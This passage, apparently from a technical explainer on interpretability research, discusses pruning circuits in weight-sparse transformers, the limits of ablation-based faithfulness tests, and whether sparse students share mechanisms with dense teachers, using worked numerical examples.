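For example, with $\theta_i = 0.1$, $\beta = 1$ and $c = 0.0001$, the substitute slope is about 0.249. If raising the mask lowers the task loss at a rate of 0.0003, the total gradient with respect to the mask is $-0.0003 + 0.0001 = -0.0002$, so $\theta_i$ rises and the node stays. If the rate is 0.00002, the gradient is $+0.00008$, so $\theta_i$ falls until it crosses zero and the node drops out. The node can return later because the smooth curve has a slope on both sides of zero.

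After this training, the researchers search for the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a target task loss, usually 0.15. They also fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's output scores, because pruned networks are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general. It can bring a weak circuit's loss below the target. If only two tokens are possible and the right one scores 1 higher than the other on every prompt, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.313$, but doubling all the scores lowers it to 0.127.

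Pruning is sensitive to its settings, so Gao and colleagues tuned them by running 256 pruning jobs for each combination of network and task. The learned masks gave much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the loss. But pruning selects only nodes, not individual edges, and often keeps nodes the circuit doesn't need. The researchers had to remove some of these by hand to get clean circuits.

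### Closing a string with twelve nodes

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its task is to decide whether a string in brackets ends with a double or a single quote. If both neurons read both input channels, the count works out like this:

| Step | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| The first MLP reads two residual channels, one for each kind of opening quote | 2 | 0 |
| One neuron detects any opening quote and another distinguishes double from single | 2 | 4 |
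| The MLP writes both results to the residual stream | 2 | 2 |
| An attention head in layer 10 reads both results | 2 | 0 |
| The head uses the detector as its key and the quote type as its value, with a nearly constant query | 3 | 2 |
| The head writes the quote type at the end of the string | 1 | 1 |

On `print("hello`, the detector gives the opening quote a large key, so the head attends to that token rather than the rest of the string. The head copies a value that is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, and that raises the score of the matching quote.

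Gao and colleagues tested parts of this account on ordinary training text as well as on the task's prompts. When they fixed the query at a constant value, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. Treating the query as constant thus loses about 18% of what the head contributes, so the simplification is good but not exact. The head's output channel was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers say they picked this channel because it was unusually clean.

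They also ran a reverse test, deleting the circuit and keeping the rest of the network. This severely reduced performance, and deleting larger circuits reduced it slightly more.

Running the circuit alone shows that its nodes are enough to do the task when everything else stays at its average. Deleting the circuit shows that the intact network needs at least some of those nodes, but a circuit with one essential node and eleven irrelevant ones could pass this test. A circuit could also pass both tests even if its nodes do something different when the rest of the network is running.

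### A circuit for a task the student does not do

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* gives evidence that such failures happen. Drori pruned two-layer sparse networks trained on short stories. These networks were students because Drori trained them with bridges to a dense network, though the tests do not use the bridges. The pruning method was close to that of Gao and colleagues. The main difference was that Drori set the nodes outside the circuit to zero instead of their average, because this usually gave much smaller circuits.

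The first test used a nonsense task. After a prompt such as "when leo went to the woods,", the next word should be "he", but Drori set the target to "is" after male names and "when" after female names. A circuit of about 30 nodes reached a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability above 95% for the target word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

The nonsense task needed more nodes, which is reassuring, but its circuit can't explain how the student does the task, because the student doesn't do it. Pruning may have found a circuit anyway because there are so many to choose from. A network with 20,000 nodes has more than $10^{96}$ subsets of 30 nodes, and pruning searches among them for one that gives the desired output. Part of the nonsense circuit may still be real, since the student has to represent the gender of names to choose pronouns. In that case,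 pruning would only have had to find an accidental route from gender to the two wrong words. Researchers could use such tasks as a control, and place little trust in a circuit that isn't much smaller than the circuit for a comparable nonsense task.

The circuit for the real pronoun task was missing an important part of the mechanism. In the student, an attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so this head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to other words. If the value is 8 on the name and 0 on the other seven tokens of a prompt, equal attention passes on 1, while an attention weight of 0.9 on the name would pass on 7.2, and both have the right sign. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the student averages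 over the whole prompt, and would miss how its attention picks out the name.

Drori also found nodes whose meaning changed when the rest of the network was removed:

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the full student |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output, layer 1, node 244 | Shows the gender of the first name at the last token | Does not depend on the first name at the last token |
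| MLP output, layer 1, node 1455 | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Does not distinguish questions from statements |

The first change is the mildest because the node's activation is higher for male names than for female names in both networks. The other two are more serious because each node helps choose the answer in the pruned circuit but doesn't carry the information needed to do so in the full student.

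### The same score from the wrong rule

The last of Drori's tests checked how circuits behave on new prompts. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules gave the same answers:

| Names | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Leo, then Mia | him | him |
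| Leo, then Alex (also male) | him | her |

The full student gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% when the names had opposite genders and 81% when they had the same gender. It must therefore rely mainly on the first name. Drori pruned this student 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits kept only the rule based on the second name, so they gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

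The student's drop from 89% to 81% may mean that the second name has a small influence. If so, some of the pruned circuits explain the student's behavior entirely by a minor influence. Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning set should rule out these circuits, but researchers have to think of the competing rule first. Repeating the pruning with different random seeds is useful even when they can't think of it. If circuits from the same student behave in opposite ways on new prompts, they can't all be right. Agreement would be weaker evidence, particularly here, because Drori tuned the settings once for each network and task and then used them in all 100 runs.

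Setting nodes to zero may have made all these problems worse. Drori says in hindsight that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but that they would have had about 100 nodes even for the simple pronoun task. A commenter on the post, however, reported that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits in their own experiments. We therefore can't assume that circuits found with mean ablation, such as the string-closing circuit, fail as often as Drori's, but they still need the same tests.

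### How normalisation can flatter a small circuit

Part of the problem may come from the normalisation just before a transformer turns its final state into token scores. Removing most of the network makes that state smaller, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and magnifies whatever remains.

In this example, one direction in the final state favours the correct answer. The network divides the state by its length, and the correct answer's lead is ten times the resulting component in that direction. The full student's state has a component of 10 in that direction and 30 in an unrelated one, so its length is $\sqrt{10^2+30^2} \approx 31.6$. Pruning reduces both components to 1.

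| | Right direction | Length used | After division | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full student | 10 | 31.6 | 0.316 | 3.16 | 0.041 |
| Circuit | 1 | 1.41 | 0.707 | 7.07 | 0.001 |
| Circuit with the full student's length | 1 | 31.6 | 0.032 | 0.32 | 0.547 |

The circuit has only a tenth of the student's evidence for the right answer, yet it appears more confident. The last row shows a possible remedy, frozen normalisation, which means running the full student first, saving the sizes it divides by, and reusing them in the circuit.

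As this explanation predicts, Drori found that circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss when normalisation was frozen. On same-gender prompts, however, circuits with frozen normalisation generalised better in the network with 3,072 residual channels but worse in the one with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggests that lucky or unlucky settings could be responsible. Drori still thinks freezing is right in principle, though it clearly doesn't solve the whole problem.

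Anyone who adds frozen normalisation to the method of Gao and colleagues should also reconsider the final rescaling of the scores, because it can undo the effect of the freeze. Multiplying the scores in the last row by 22 would bring the lead back to about 7.

### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits do not meet causal scrubbing, the standard they consider strongest. Causal scrubbing has two requirements. First, if two values of a node have the same meaning under an explanation, swapping one for the other must not affect performance. For example, if a neuron is supposed to mean only "inside a double-quoted string", any value it takes inside such strings should work equally well. Second, if a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its activation with any value it takes on the pretraining text must not affect performance.

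The circuits meet the first requirement on some tasks but not in general. Some nodes carry information in their exact strength, and one node in the bracket-counting circuit has three meaningful levels. Mean ablation is a weaker form of the second requirement because it tests only one value for each irrelevant node. In early experiments, the researchers found the full requirement much harder to satisfy.

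A small example shows why. A circuit puts the right answer ahead by 2, and a node outside it adds 1.5 to this lead on half the prompts and subtracts 1.5 on the other half. Mean ablation sets the node's contribution to zero, which gives a loss of 0.127 and meets the target of 0.15. Replacing the node's activation with a randomly chosen real one gives a lead of 3.5 or 0.5, and the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{-3.5}) + \tfrac12\ln(1+e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.252.$$

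The circuit now fails, although its own nodes haven't changed.

Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is still good enough to be useful, and they respond to three objections. The first is that it can put a network into states that never occur naturally. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that an unnatural state should usually hurt performance. The second objection is that the effects on performance are unpredictable. They reply that this adds noise and probably makes circuits look worse on average. The third is that averaging removes variation the network needs. They say the reverse test makes this less of a worry.

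The first two replies are unconvincing because pruning chooses the circuit by how well it performs under ablation, instead of fixing it before the ablation. Even if unnatural states usually hurt performance, the search can find the rare combinations that help. Drori's nonsense circuit seems to be one such combination, although Drori found it with zero ablation. The reverse test might not catch this problem either. For example, the pronoun circuit without an attention pattern probably contains value nodes that the student really uses, so deleting them should hurt the student.

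Mean ablation has an advantage over another common method, which replaces activations with those from a paired prompt. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the replacement leaves the name intact and the method misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Gao and colleagues found that this method made good scores easier to achieve but gave less satisfying circuits.

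The kind of ablation also affects what the circuit has to compute. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments often differ, including the text used to calculate the averages. If every prompt in a task ends where a name should follow, averages over those prompts preserve that information, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Averages over general text remove it, so the circuit must also compute that a name comes next. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers report which averages they used.

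### Choosing what to ablate at random or by attack

The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit at once. A commenter on Drori's post, who works on a related method, explained that this can mislead because pruning can remove several important nodes whose effects cancel out, and the network will still give the right answer.

Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a lead of 2. Outside the circuit, node A adds 3 to that lead and node B subtracts 3. An ablated node contributes nothing.

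| Nodes left running outside the circuit | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, as in the full student | 2 | 0.127 |
| Neither, as in the usual test | 2 | 0.127 |
| A only | 5 | 0.007 |
| B only | −1 | 1.313 |

The usual test suggests that neither node matters, but removing A alone makes the student give the wrong answer. A stricter test would require the circuit to work whichever outside nodes are left running. If $N$ is the set of all nodes and $C$ is the circuit, the condition is

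$$\max_{R \subseteq N \setminus C} \mathcal L_{\text{task}}(C \cup R) \le 0.15,$$

where $R$ is the set of outside nodes left running. The usual test checks only the case where $R$ is empty.

There are too many choices of $R$ to check them all, so one option is to sample some at random. In the example, a quarter of random choices leave only B running, and the average loss is 0.39, so sampling easily reveals the problem. If the damage appeared only for one combination of 20 nodes, random sampling would find it about once in a million attempts. Researchers can instead use gradient ascent to search for the most damaging combination, which they call adversarial ablation.

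Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use adversarial ablation to split up the weights of a dense 67-million-parameter language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and try to explain each output with as few pieces as possible. They call an explanation mechanistically faithful if every set of pieces that includes the important ones is enough to produce the output. An earlier version used random ablations, but they replaced these with adversarial ones to make the explanations more faithful. According to the post that announced the paper, the adversarial search seemed important for identifying which pieces mattered, and this casts some doubt on the circuits that most other methods find.

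An adversarial test can also be too strict. With enough freedom, the search can break even a faithful circuit by adding up small random effects from many irrelevant nodes. The commenter's group limits this by requiring one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs, so the search can't tailor the noise to each input. An adversarial test would also reject a circuit that omits two nodes, A and B, whose effects cancel on every real input. Some researchers may accept that circuit as an account of normal behaviour, but it would wrongly predict the effect of editing A.

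Drori tried a simpler measure, counting how many of the student's 20 or so most important nodes appear in the circuit. All the circuits scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no clear meaning. Drori suspects that they only keep the network's activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. If so, leaving them out might be harmless, so Drori doesn't consider this measure reliable.

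### Reading single weights across all text

Drori says these objections show a flaw in the pruning algorithm used to find circuits and reveal little about whether sparse training itself is promising, though they leave the 16-fold difference in circuit size uncertain.

A July 2026 study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tests sparse training without looking for circuits. The researchers set one weight to zero, run the network on a large sample of general text, and record where its predictions change. A language model then looks at the places where the weight mattered most and writes up to 100 short Python rules for when it matters. One rule, for a weight in a sparse network from Gao and colleagues, applies when the token is `import` or `from`.

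To test a rule, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, then do the reverse. Let $L_0$ here be the normal loss, $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss without the weight, $L_{\text{in}}$ the loss with the weight active only where the rule applies, and $L_{\text{out}}$ the loss with it active only elsewhere. The rule's score is

$$s = \min\left(\frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{in}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0},\; 1 - \frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{out}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}\right).$$

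Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. Restoring it only where the rule applies recovers 0.00036 of that increase, and restoring it only elsewhere recovers 0.00004. Both terms of the score are 0.9, so the score is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if it scores at least 0.75 with a rule that applies to at most half of the text. A random rule that applies to half the text would score about 0.5. For the `import` or `from` rule, restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered the whole increase, and restoring it elsewhere recovered none.

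According to the abstract of the latest version, 12–31% of weights in the sparse networks have a single short description that identifies their use. An ICML 2026 abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse networks and 5–9% for dense ones. A single check on new text overstates how interpretable dense networks are, though, since almost none of their interpretable weights also passed the stricter test on ten samples.

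Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the share of interpretable weights by up to about 30 percentage points, but the sparse networks always scored higher than the dense ones. That ordering is better evidence for sparse training than any single percentage.

The study also shows that a label for a whole neuron can leave out much of what the neuron does. One neuron in Drori's sparse network appears to detect verbs of speech. The researchers examined the 20 incoming weights, out of 86, that had the strongest effects. Six raise the neuron's activation on words such as "said" and "whispered", three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. The remaining four have narrower roles. Not every weight's rule passed the test individually.

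Rules based on only one token can miss a weight's role entirely. One weight in the string-closing mechanism stops the network from predicting a closing quote too early. The best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83.

Removing one weight at a time avoids the misleading combinations that pruning finds, but it doesn't show how the weights work together to close a string or choose a pronoun. This method may also underestimate weights that have backups, since removing one of them changes little. With a good rule, researchers can tell when a weight matters but not what it computes, so they still need circuits and a more reliable way to extract them.

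## Testing whether the circuit is also the teacher's

Suppose a teacher and its student both add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The teacher adds $a$ and $b$ first, so halfway through it holds $(a+b,\; c)$. The student adds $b$ and $c$ first, so it holds $(a,\; b+c)$. A researcher who analyzes the student will correctly find that it computes $b+c$ first, and any good test of circuit faithfulness will confirm this. But that circuit doesn't describe the teacher, even though the two networks give the same output on every input.

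Now add a bridge that turns the student's pair $(x, y)$ into $(x + y/2,\; y/2)$. The two translated numbers still sum to $x+y$, so a hybrid pass that starts in the student and finishes in the teacher always gives the right total. The translated state is wrong, though. The teacher should receive $a+b$ and $c$, but it receives $a + (b+c)/2$ and $(b+c)/2$. If the inputs are independent, with mean zero and equal variance $\sigma^2$, the normalised squared error is

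$$\frac{\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{c-b}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{b-c}{2}\right)^2\right]}{\mathbb E\left[(a+b)^2 + c^2\right]} = \frac{\sigma^2}{3\sigma^2} = \frac13.$$

More training would not reduce this error because the student has already merged $b$ and $c$, and the best linear map can only estimate each as half of their sum.

An interchange intervention also shows the difference. Suppose we run the teacher on the base input $(1, 2, 3)$ and replace the teacher's first number with a value from the source input $(4, 5, 7)$. On the source, the teacher's own first number is $4+5=9$. The student holds $(4, 12)$, which the bridge turns into $(10, 6)$.

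| Replacement in the teacher | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 6 |
| First number, from the teacher's own run | (9, 3) | 12 |
| First number, from the student through the bridge | (10, 3) | 13 |
| Both numbers, from the student through the bridge | (10, 6) | 16 |

The last row is an ordinary hybrid pass, and 16 is the correct total for the source input. The mismatch appears only when the researcher replaces part of the state and compares the result with that of the same replacement in the teacher. Accurate hybrid passes therefore do not show that two networks share a mechanism.

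### Hybrid passes between unrelated networks

Real networks can pass the hybrid test with even less in common. A hybrid pass through a trained map is called "model stitching". In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) started with a network that had learned to classify plain coloured images, with one colour for each of ten classes. They connected its early layers to the later layers of a network trained on greyscale handwritten digits, and trained only the map between them. The combination classified the colours with 100% accuracy, while the digit network alone scored 99.0% on digits. The coloured images contained no shapes, so the first network had no information about digits to pass on. Stitching also succeeded when they replaced the first network's activations with random vectors in ten clusters.

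With ten classes, the map only has to send each cluster to some state that the later layers assign to the right class. A hybrid pass between language models has to reproduce a distribution over thousands of tokens, which is much harder to do by accident. But many circuit studies use tasks with only two possible answers, and a map trained on only one of those tasks would just have to produce states that lead to the right one of the two.

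Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, explain that a map trained only on the final accuracy tends to succeed by pushing the receiving network into states that it never reaches by itself but that still produce the right answer. To test this way of measuring similarity, they compared the layers of an image classifier with one another. Each layer should be most similar to itself, but with maps trained on accuracy, this was true of only 64% of layers in one architecture and 24% in another, a small vision transformer. With maps fitted directly to the activations, it was true of all of them.

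This supports Gao and colleagues' decision to include a squared error on activations among their bridge losses. But a low error does not identify matching layers in separately trained networks. When Balogh and Jelasity compared vision transformers trained from different random weights, the layer with the smallest activation error was the corresponding one only 25% of the time.

### Steering the teacher through the student

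The most direct evidence that a sparse student can explain a dense teacher comes from two experiments by Gao and colleagues. They trained two bridged students for the same teacher. In each student, they extracted a circuit for one task and picked a channel that mattered to it and had a clear meaning. They then changed the channel's value and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the teacher.

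The first channel encoded whether a string had opened with a double or single quote, and the student's last attention layer read it. The researchers gave the teacher a double-quoted string and moved the channel towards its value for a single-quoted string. As they increased the steering strength from 0 to 1, the teacher's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

The second task was to predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. The channel fed the student's last MLP and was strongly negative throughout lines that began with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should end in a colon. The researchers gave the teacher code ending in `return True` and moved the channel towards its value for `while True`. The teacher's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than in the quote experiment. Gao and colleagues describe this as consistent with a partial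 edit of the teacher's information about how the line should end.

The researchers chose both channels for their roles in the students, so the changes could easily have had no effect on the teacher. The results are good evidence that these two decoder rows point in directions that influence the intended predictions, but much weaker evidence that the rest of each student's circuit exists in the teacher.

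For example, the two adding networks would pass the same test perfectly, even though the teacher never computes $b+c$. Changing the student's first number from 1 to 4 raises its output from 6 to 9. The bridge converts this change into $(3, 0)$, which also raises the teacher's output from 6 to 9. Changing the student's second number from 5 to 12 raises both outputs to 13. Real networks are less linear, so a wrong match is more likely to cause a visible failure, but this kind of steering cannot rule out a wrong match.

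The quote experiment may also be easier to pass than it looks. The opening quote is itself a token, so its type is available at that position. Even a student with random weights would carry this information in its residual stream, and a trained decoder could translate it into the teacher's direction for quote type. The colon experiment is harder in this respect, because the last token on both lines is `True` and the network has to bring information forward from the start of the line. Its effect is weaker, but it may be better evidence of what the student learned.

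Several controls would help separate these possibilities. Gao and colleagues do not report repeating the procedure with an untrained student, and each experiment relies on one hand-picked channel in one student. A label in the plots suggests that they compared the bridge with a random direction, but the text does not explain how they chose that direction or discuss the result. Another useful control would be to replace the teacher's activations with its own activations from the other prompt. The resulting change in its prediction would show how much of the possible effect the bridge achieves.

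### A prediction that also held for dense models

Another way to test a circuit is to use it to predict a mistake. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that decides whether a list in Python code should end with `]` or `]]`. This network had no teacher. Its circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 combines them into a detector of opening brackets.
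2. An attention head averages the detector over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one residual channel. A higher average stands for deeper nesting.
3. A head in layer 4 compares this average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the head raises the score of `]]`.

An average is a poor way to count, because it depends on how many other tokens there are. Suppose that the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and that the threshold is 0.15:

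| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |

The sparse network made both mistakes. On long nested lists, its errors closely followed the falling value of the channel that stores the average. The researchers found these inputs by reasoning from the circuit, which is strong evidence that the circuit describes how the sparse network works.

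They then tested dense models of similar ability on the long lists, and these models failed too. This makes it less likely that the weakness is specific to sparse training, and fits what we would expect if the dense models also average over the context. But a dense model could fail on long lists for other reasons, such as having seen few of them in training. A more specific test would lengthen the context without changing the list, for example by adding a long comment before it. A network that averages over the whole context should still fail, while one that tracks the brackets should do better. Researchers could also find the direction that represents nesting depth in the dense model and check whether the activation along it shrinks in proportion to the number of tokens.

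Sparse and dense models' losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models. Gao and colleagues cite this as a preliminary sign that the two kinds of model behave similarly, but it is weaker evidence, because some tokens are harder to predict than others and any two competent language models will tend to have higher losses on the same ones. The two adding networks' losses would correlate perfectly, since the networks make identical predictions.

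Comparisons of the two models' important parts are more specific. Examples are the overlap Draye and colleagues found between the heads of GPT-2 and its sparse copy, and the correlation between causal scores after circuit distillation. But these comparisons don't show whether matching parts carry the same information.

### Checking the method where the answer is known

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a large dense network, so it is hard to measure how often these methods identify it correctly. *Sparse Transformer* offers a partial solution, which is to test the methods on a model whose basic units are known. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active on any token, so its output is a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron.

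*Sparse Transformer* uses one of these MLPs to compare two ways of recovering the vectors. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, which makes it a sparse student of a single layer. A sparse autoencoder sees only the output and learns to reconstruct it. Both had 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time, exactly like the MLP itself. To score each method, the researchers took every true vector $v_i$, found the learned vector $r_j$ closest to it in direction, and averaged the similarities over the $N$ true vectors:

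$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(v_i, r_j).$$

| | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Similarity to the true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |

The transcoder also did better when the researchers changed the number of active features or used other sparsity rules, with three random seeds for each setting. With only four active features, for example, the similarities were 0.661 and 0.378.

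The result is surprising because the autoencoder seems to have the easier job. It receives the same vector it has to reconstruct, and the true vectors were among the solutions available to it. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using convenient features that the network does not use, whereas a transcoder also has to learn which inputs produce which outputs. This is encouraging for distillation in general, since a student also has to learn the computation. It also suggests that training a bridge only as an autoencoder would be a mistake.

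Even so, the transcoder recovered the true vectors only approximately, although it had the right number of features, the right sparsity and an error of only 1%. Its average cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions in this model's 256 dimensions would already score roughly 0.24, because the score uses the closest of 8,192 candidates. The average could also combine some nearly exact matches with many poor ones. A researcher working on an ordinary teacher would see the low error but could not compute the similarity, because the true vectors would be unknown.

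The known answer covers the model's neurons, and researchers still have to search for the circuits that connect them. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons across the five layers preserved 95% of the original probability of the word "eat". Removing these neurons cut the probability to about a fifth. Of 16 prompts, 15 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that preserved at least 95% of the right word's probability, and the median circuit size was 12 neurons.

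Some of these circuits had backups. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" with 96% of the original probability, but removing them still left about 90% of it. Neurons like these would be a poor choice for comparing a teacher with a student. If removing them from one network changes little, removing their counterparts from the other should also change little, but so would removing almost any irrelevant neurons.

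### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

The second experiment in *Sparse Transformer* reverses the usual roles by training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. The researchers trained it only on the squared difference between the two outputs, with no language-modelling loss, and reached a normalised error of 0.078. They could then examine how each sparse neuron was represented when it had to share the smaller MLP's neurons with others.

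When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the dense layer's activity. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what each dense neuron represented. These figures are consistent, since the sparse layer has eight times as many neurons and $20 \times 8 = 160$. One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated functions. One of the four responded to "own" and promoted words for body parts, while another responded to "upon" and promoted time expressions.

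The mixing also showed in the weights. The researchers averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons behind each dense neuron, giving more weight to those that contributed more. The average had a typical cosine similarity of 0.60 with the dense neuron's actual weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the assignments.

This is the process the superposition hypothesis describes, in a model trained on real text. It makes the basic idea behind sparse students more plausible, because it shows that a dense layer can be a compressed version of a wider sparse one. But the researchers built the dense layer from a sparse original, so the experiment cannot show that dense networks trained in the ordinary way are also compressed versions of sparse ones. The researchers also measured which neurons are active together, but did not check the results by intervening on the dense layer.

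If ordinary teachers resemble this dense layer, matching each student neuron to a single teacher neuron will usually fail. Even here, where one layer learned directly from the other, each sparse neuron corresponded to about 20 dense ones. Maps between whole activation vectors, such as bridges, are better suited to the task, but they may still struggle to separate features that often occur together, because the dense layer tended to represent such features with the same neurons.

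### When the map is too flexible

A more powerful map between two networks will always fit at least as well as a simpler one, but it can make interchange interventions meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for maps between a network and an algorithm, such as "add $a$ and $b$, then add $c$". If the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it.

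The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any desired output, each layer has a state that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from a layer's state and compute the values the algorithm would have at that point. After an interchange, the map can produce a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. This works even if the network doesn't use the algorithm, because the map encodes it.

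The researchers also trained such maps in practice. In one experiment, the algorithm determined which of two people receives an object, as in the earlier example with Anna and Tom. They measured how often an interchange in the network produced the answer the algorithm predicted. With a flexible map, the rate was 100% for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a small network for comparing pairs of inputs, the rate was still above 80% with random weights.

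Linear maps gave less misleading scores. As one of the language models trained, a linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's real ability, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify a preference for linear maps. The linear map's score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

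The adding example shows how a linear map can do this. Suppose a third network keeps $a$, $b$ and $c$ separate and adds all three in its last step. A linear map can rotate its state so that one coordinate is proportional to $a+b$ and another to $a-b$. If we run the network on $(1, 2, 3)$ and take only the $a+b$ coordinate from $(4, 5, 7)$, then $a+b$ becomes 9 while $a-b$ stays at $-1$. The state is now $(4, 5, 3)$ and the output is 12, the same as the teacher's output under this swap. The same method works for $b+c$. The third network therefore passes the tests for the teacher's first step and the student's, although it performs neither. One way to catch this is to check whether the network still holds information that the teacher has discarded. The teacher no longer holds $a$ separately after its first step, but the third network does.

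Gao and colleagues use nearly linear bridges, which limits this problem. But training also adjusts the student's weights to make the bridges fit, so a simple bridge does not guarantee a meaningful match.

### Swapping information in both directions

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, compares two networks by exchanging only the information that affects their behaviour. Let $h_T$ and $h_S$ be the states of the two networks at some depth. Each network gets a learned matrix, $Q_T$ or $Q_S$, which rotates its state and may rescale it so that the relevant information falls in the same few coordinates in both. If the two networks have the same width, the new state of the first is

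$$h_T' = Q_T^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_T h_T + D\,Q_S h_S\big],$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. The method makes swaps in both directions between the networks and also within each one, and it checks whether the outputs change as they should.

Swaps need to be tested in both directions, because a bridge can pass on information that the first network carries but doesn't use. For example, the student that picks the closing quote from the function name still carries the type of the opening quote. A bridge could pass that information to the teacher, which would then close the string correctly. Swapping in the other direction exposes the failure, because putting the teacher's quote type into the student doesn't change the student's answer.

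Grant tested the method on small networks trained to count, all more than 99.99% accurate. The recurrent networks encoded numbers differently depending on the task, so high accuracy did not guarantee that their internal states were interchangeable.

### When agreement breaks down on new data

A student that matches its teacher on text similar to its training data can differ from it on other text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this by simplifying part of a transformer and comparing the result with the original. They kept nearly everything else in the network the same instead of training a separate student, so their simplified models could match the original much more easily than a separate student could.

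Their first transformers learned to close brackets in sequences with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The researchers reduced the keys and queries of the second attention layer from 32 dimensions to as few as four, keeping the directions in which they varied most. On bracket patterns that had appeared in training, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

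A different simplification, in which the second layer attended only to the token with the highest score, failed in the opposite way. The simplified model matched the original well on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. A researcher who relied on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy on those sequences. This error is more worrying for safety work because researchers could miss a teacher's failure on unusual inputs that the student handles correctly.

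The problem also appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplified heads agreed less often with the original on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for predictions that require precise use of the context, such as closing a bracket or repeating a variable name. For repeated names, simplifying one head that seemed to copy earlier text reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages.

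Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification can keep the features that vary most and lose weaker ones that matter only for unusual inputs. Training creates a similar pressure in a sparse student, because the number of connections is limited and training will favor those that reduce the loss most over the training text.

Ordinary held-out examples may not reveal that a match is superficial. The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues scored well on new sentences that used the same names as the training sentences, but a map tested on names it had never seen scored low. The test data has to differ from the training data in a way that would lower the score of a superficial match.

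### The tests in order

The following order starts with the cheapest tests, and a student that fails an early one gives little reason to run the rest.

1. Measure the match on held-out inputs. Compare the two networks' outputs, the bridges' squared errors and the hybrid passes on text that neither the student nor the bridges saw in training. Some of this text should be of a new kind, such as single quotes after `print(`, longer lists or another programming language. If the match is good only on familiar text, any explanation of the teacher should cover only that text.

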